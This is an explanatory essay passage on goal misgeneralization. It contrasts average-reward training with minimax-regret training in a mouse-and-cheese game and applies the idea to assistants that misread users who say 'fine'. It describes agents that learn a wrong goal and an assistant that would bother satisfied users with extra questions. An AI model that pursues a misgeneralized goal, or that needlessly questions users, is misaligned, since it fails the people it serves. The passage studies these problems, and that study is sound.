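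Ordinary training maximizes average reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average. When α is smaller than the error that training tolerates, this mouse can count as fully trained. Training can instead minimize the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent earned. An adversary keeps choosing the levels where regret is greatest, so a mouse that ignores the cheese will soon face many levels with the cheese away from the corner.

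A mouse that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret in any level. If training gets within ε of that ideal, the mouse's regret is at most ε in every level, so its average regret over any mixture of levels it meets later is also at most ε.

Ordinary training in this game produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. They were less reliable in a harder game with keys and chests, where one did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. They also can't select a level that separates the goals unless they can find or create one.

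For an assistant, the equivalent of a separating level is a user who means something else by "fine". Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in these cases, which is a problem if it comes from users' feedback. The indirect user who wants changes says "fine" 70% of the time, so a system that reads her as a plain speaker would record little regret, and the adversary would fail to select the users it is meant to find.

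Simulated users could solve this problem because each has a stated purpose against which researchers can score the result. An adversary could then look for signalling habits that mislead the assistant and make those habits more common in training. If that raised the share of indirect users from 10% to 50% of training partners, then after three "fine"s and one rewrite, an ideal assistant would put the probability that the user is satisfied at 0.13 instead of 0.53.

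But unlike the mouse, which can see where the cheese is, an assistant can't see a new user's habit, so some regret is unavoidable. Plain speakers would bear part of it. After a single "fine" from a satisfied plain speaker, the same assistant would be only 62% sure that she meant it, compared with 89% for the assistant with a fixed reading, and would probably bother her with more questions.
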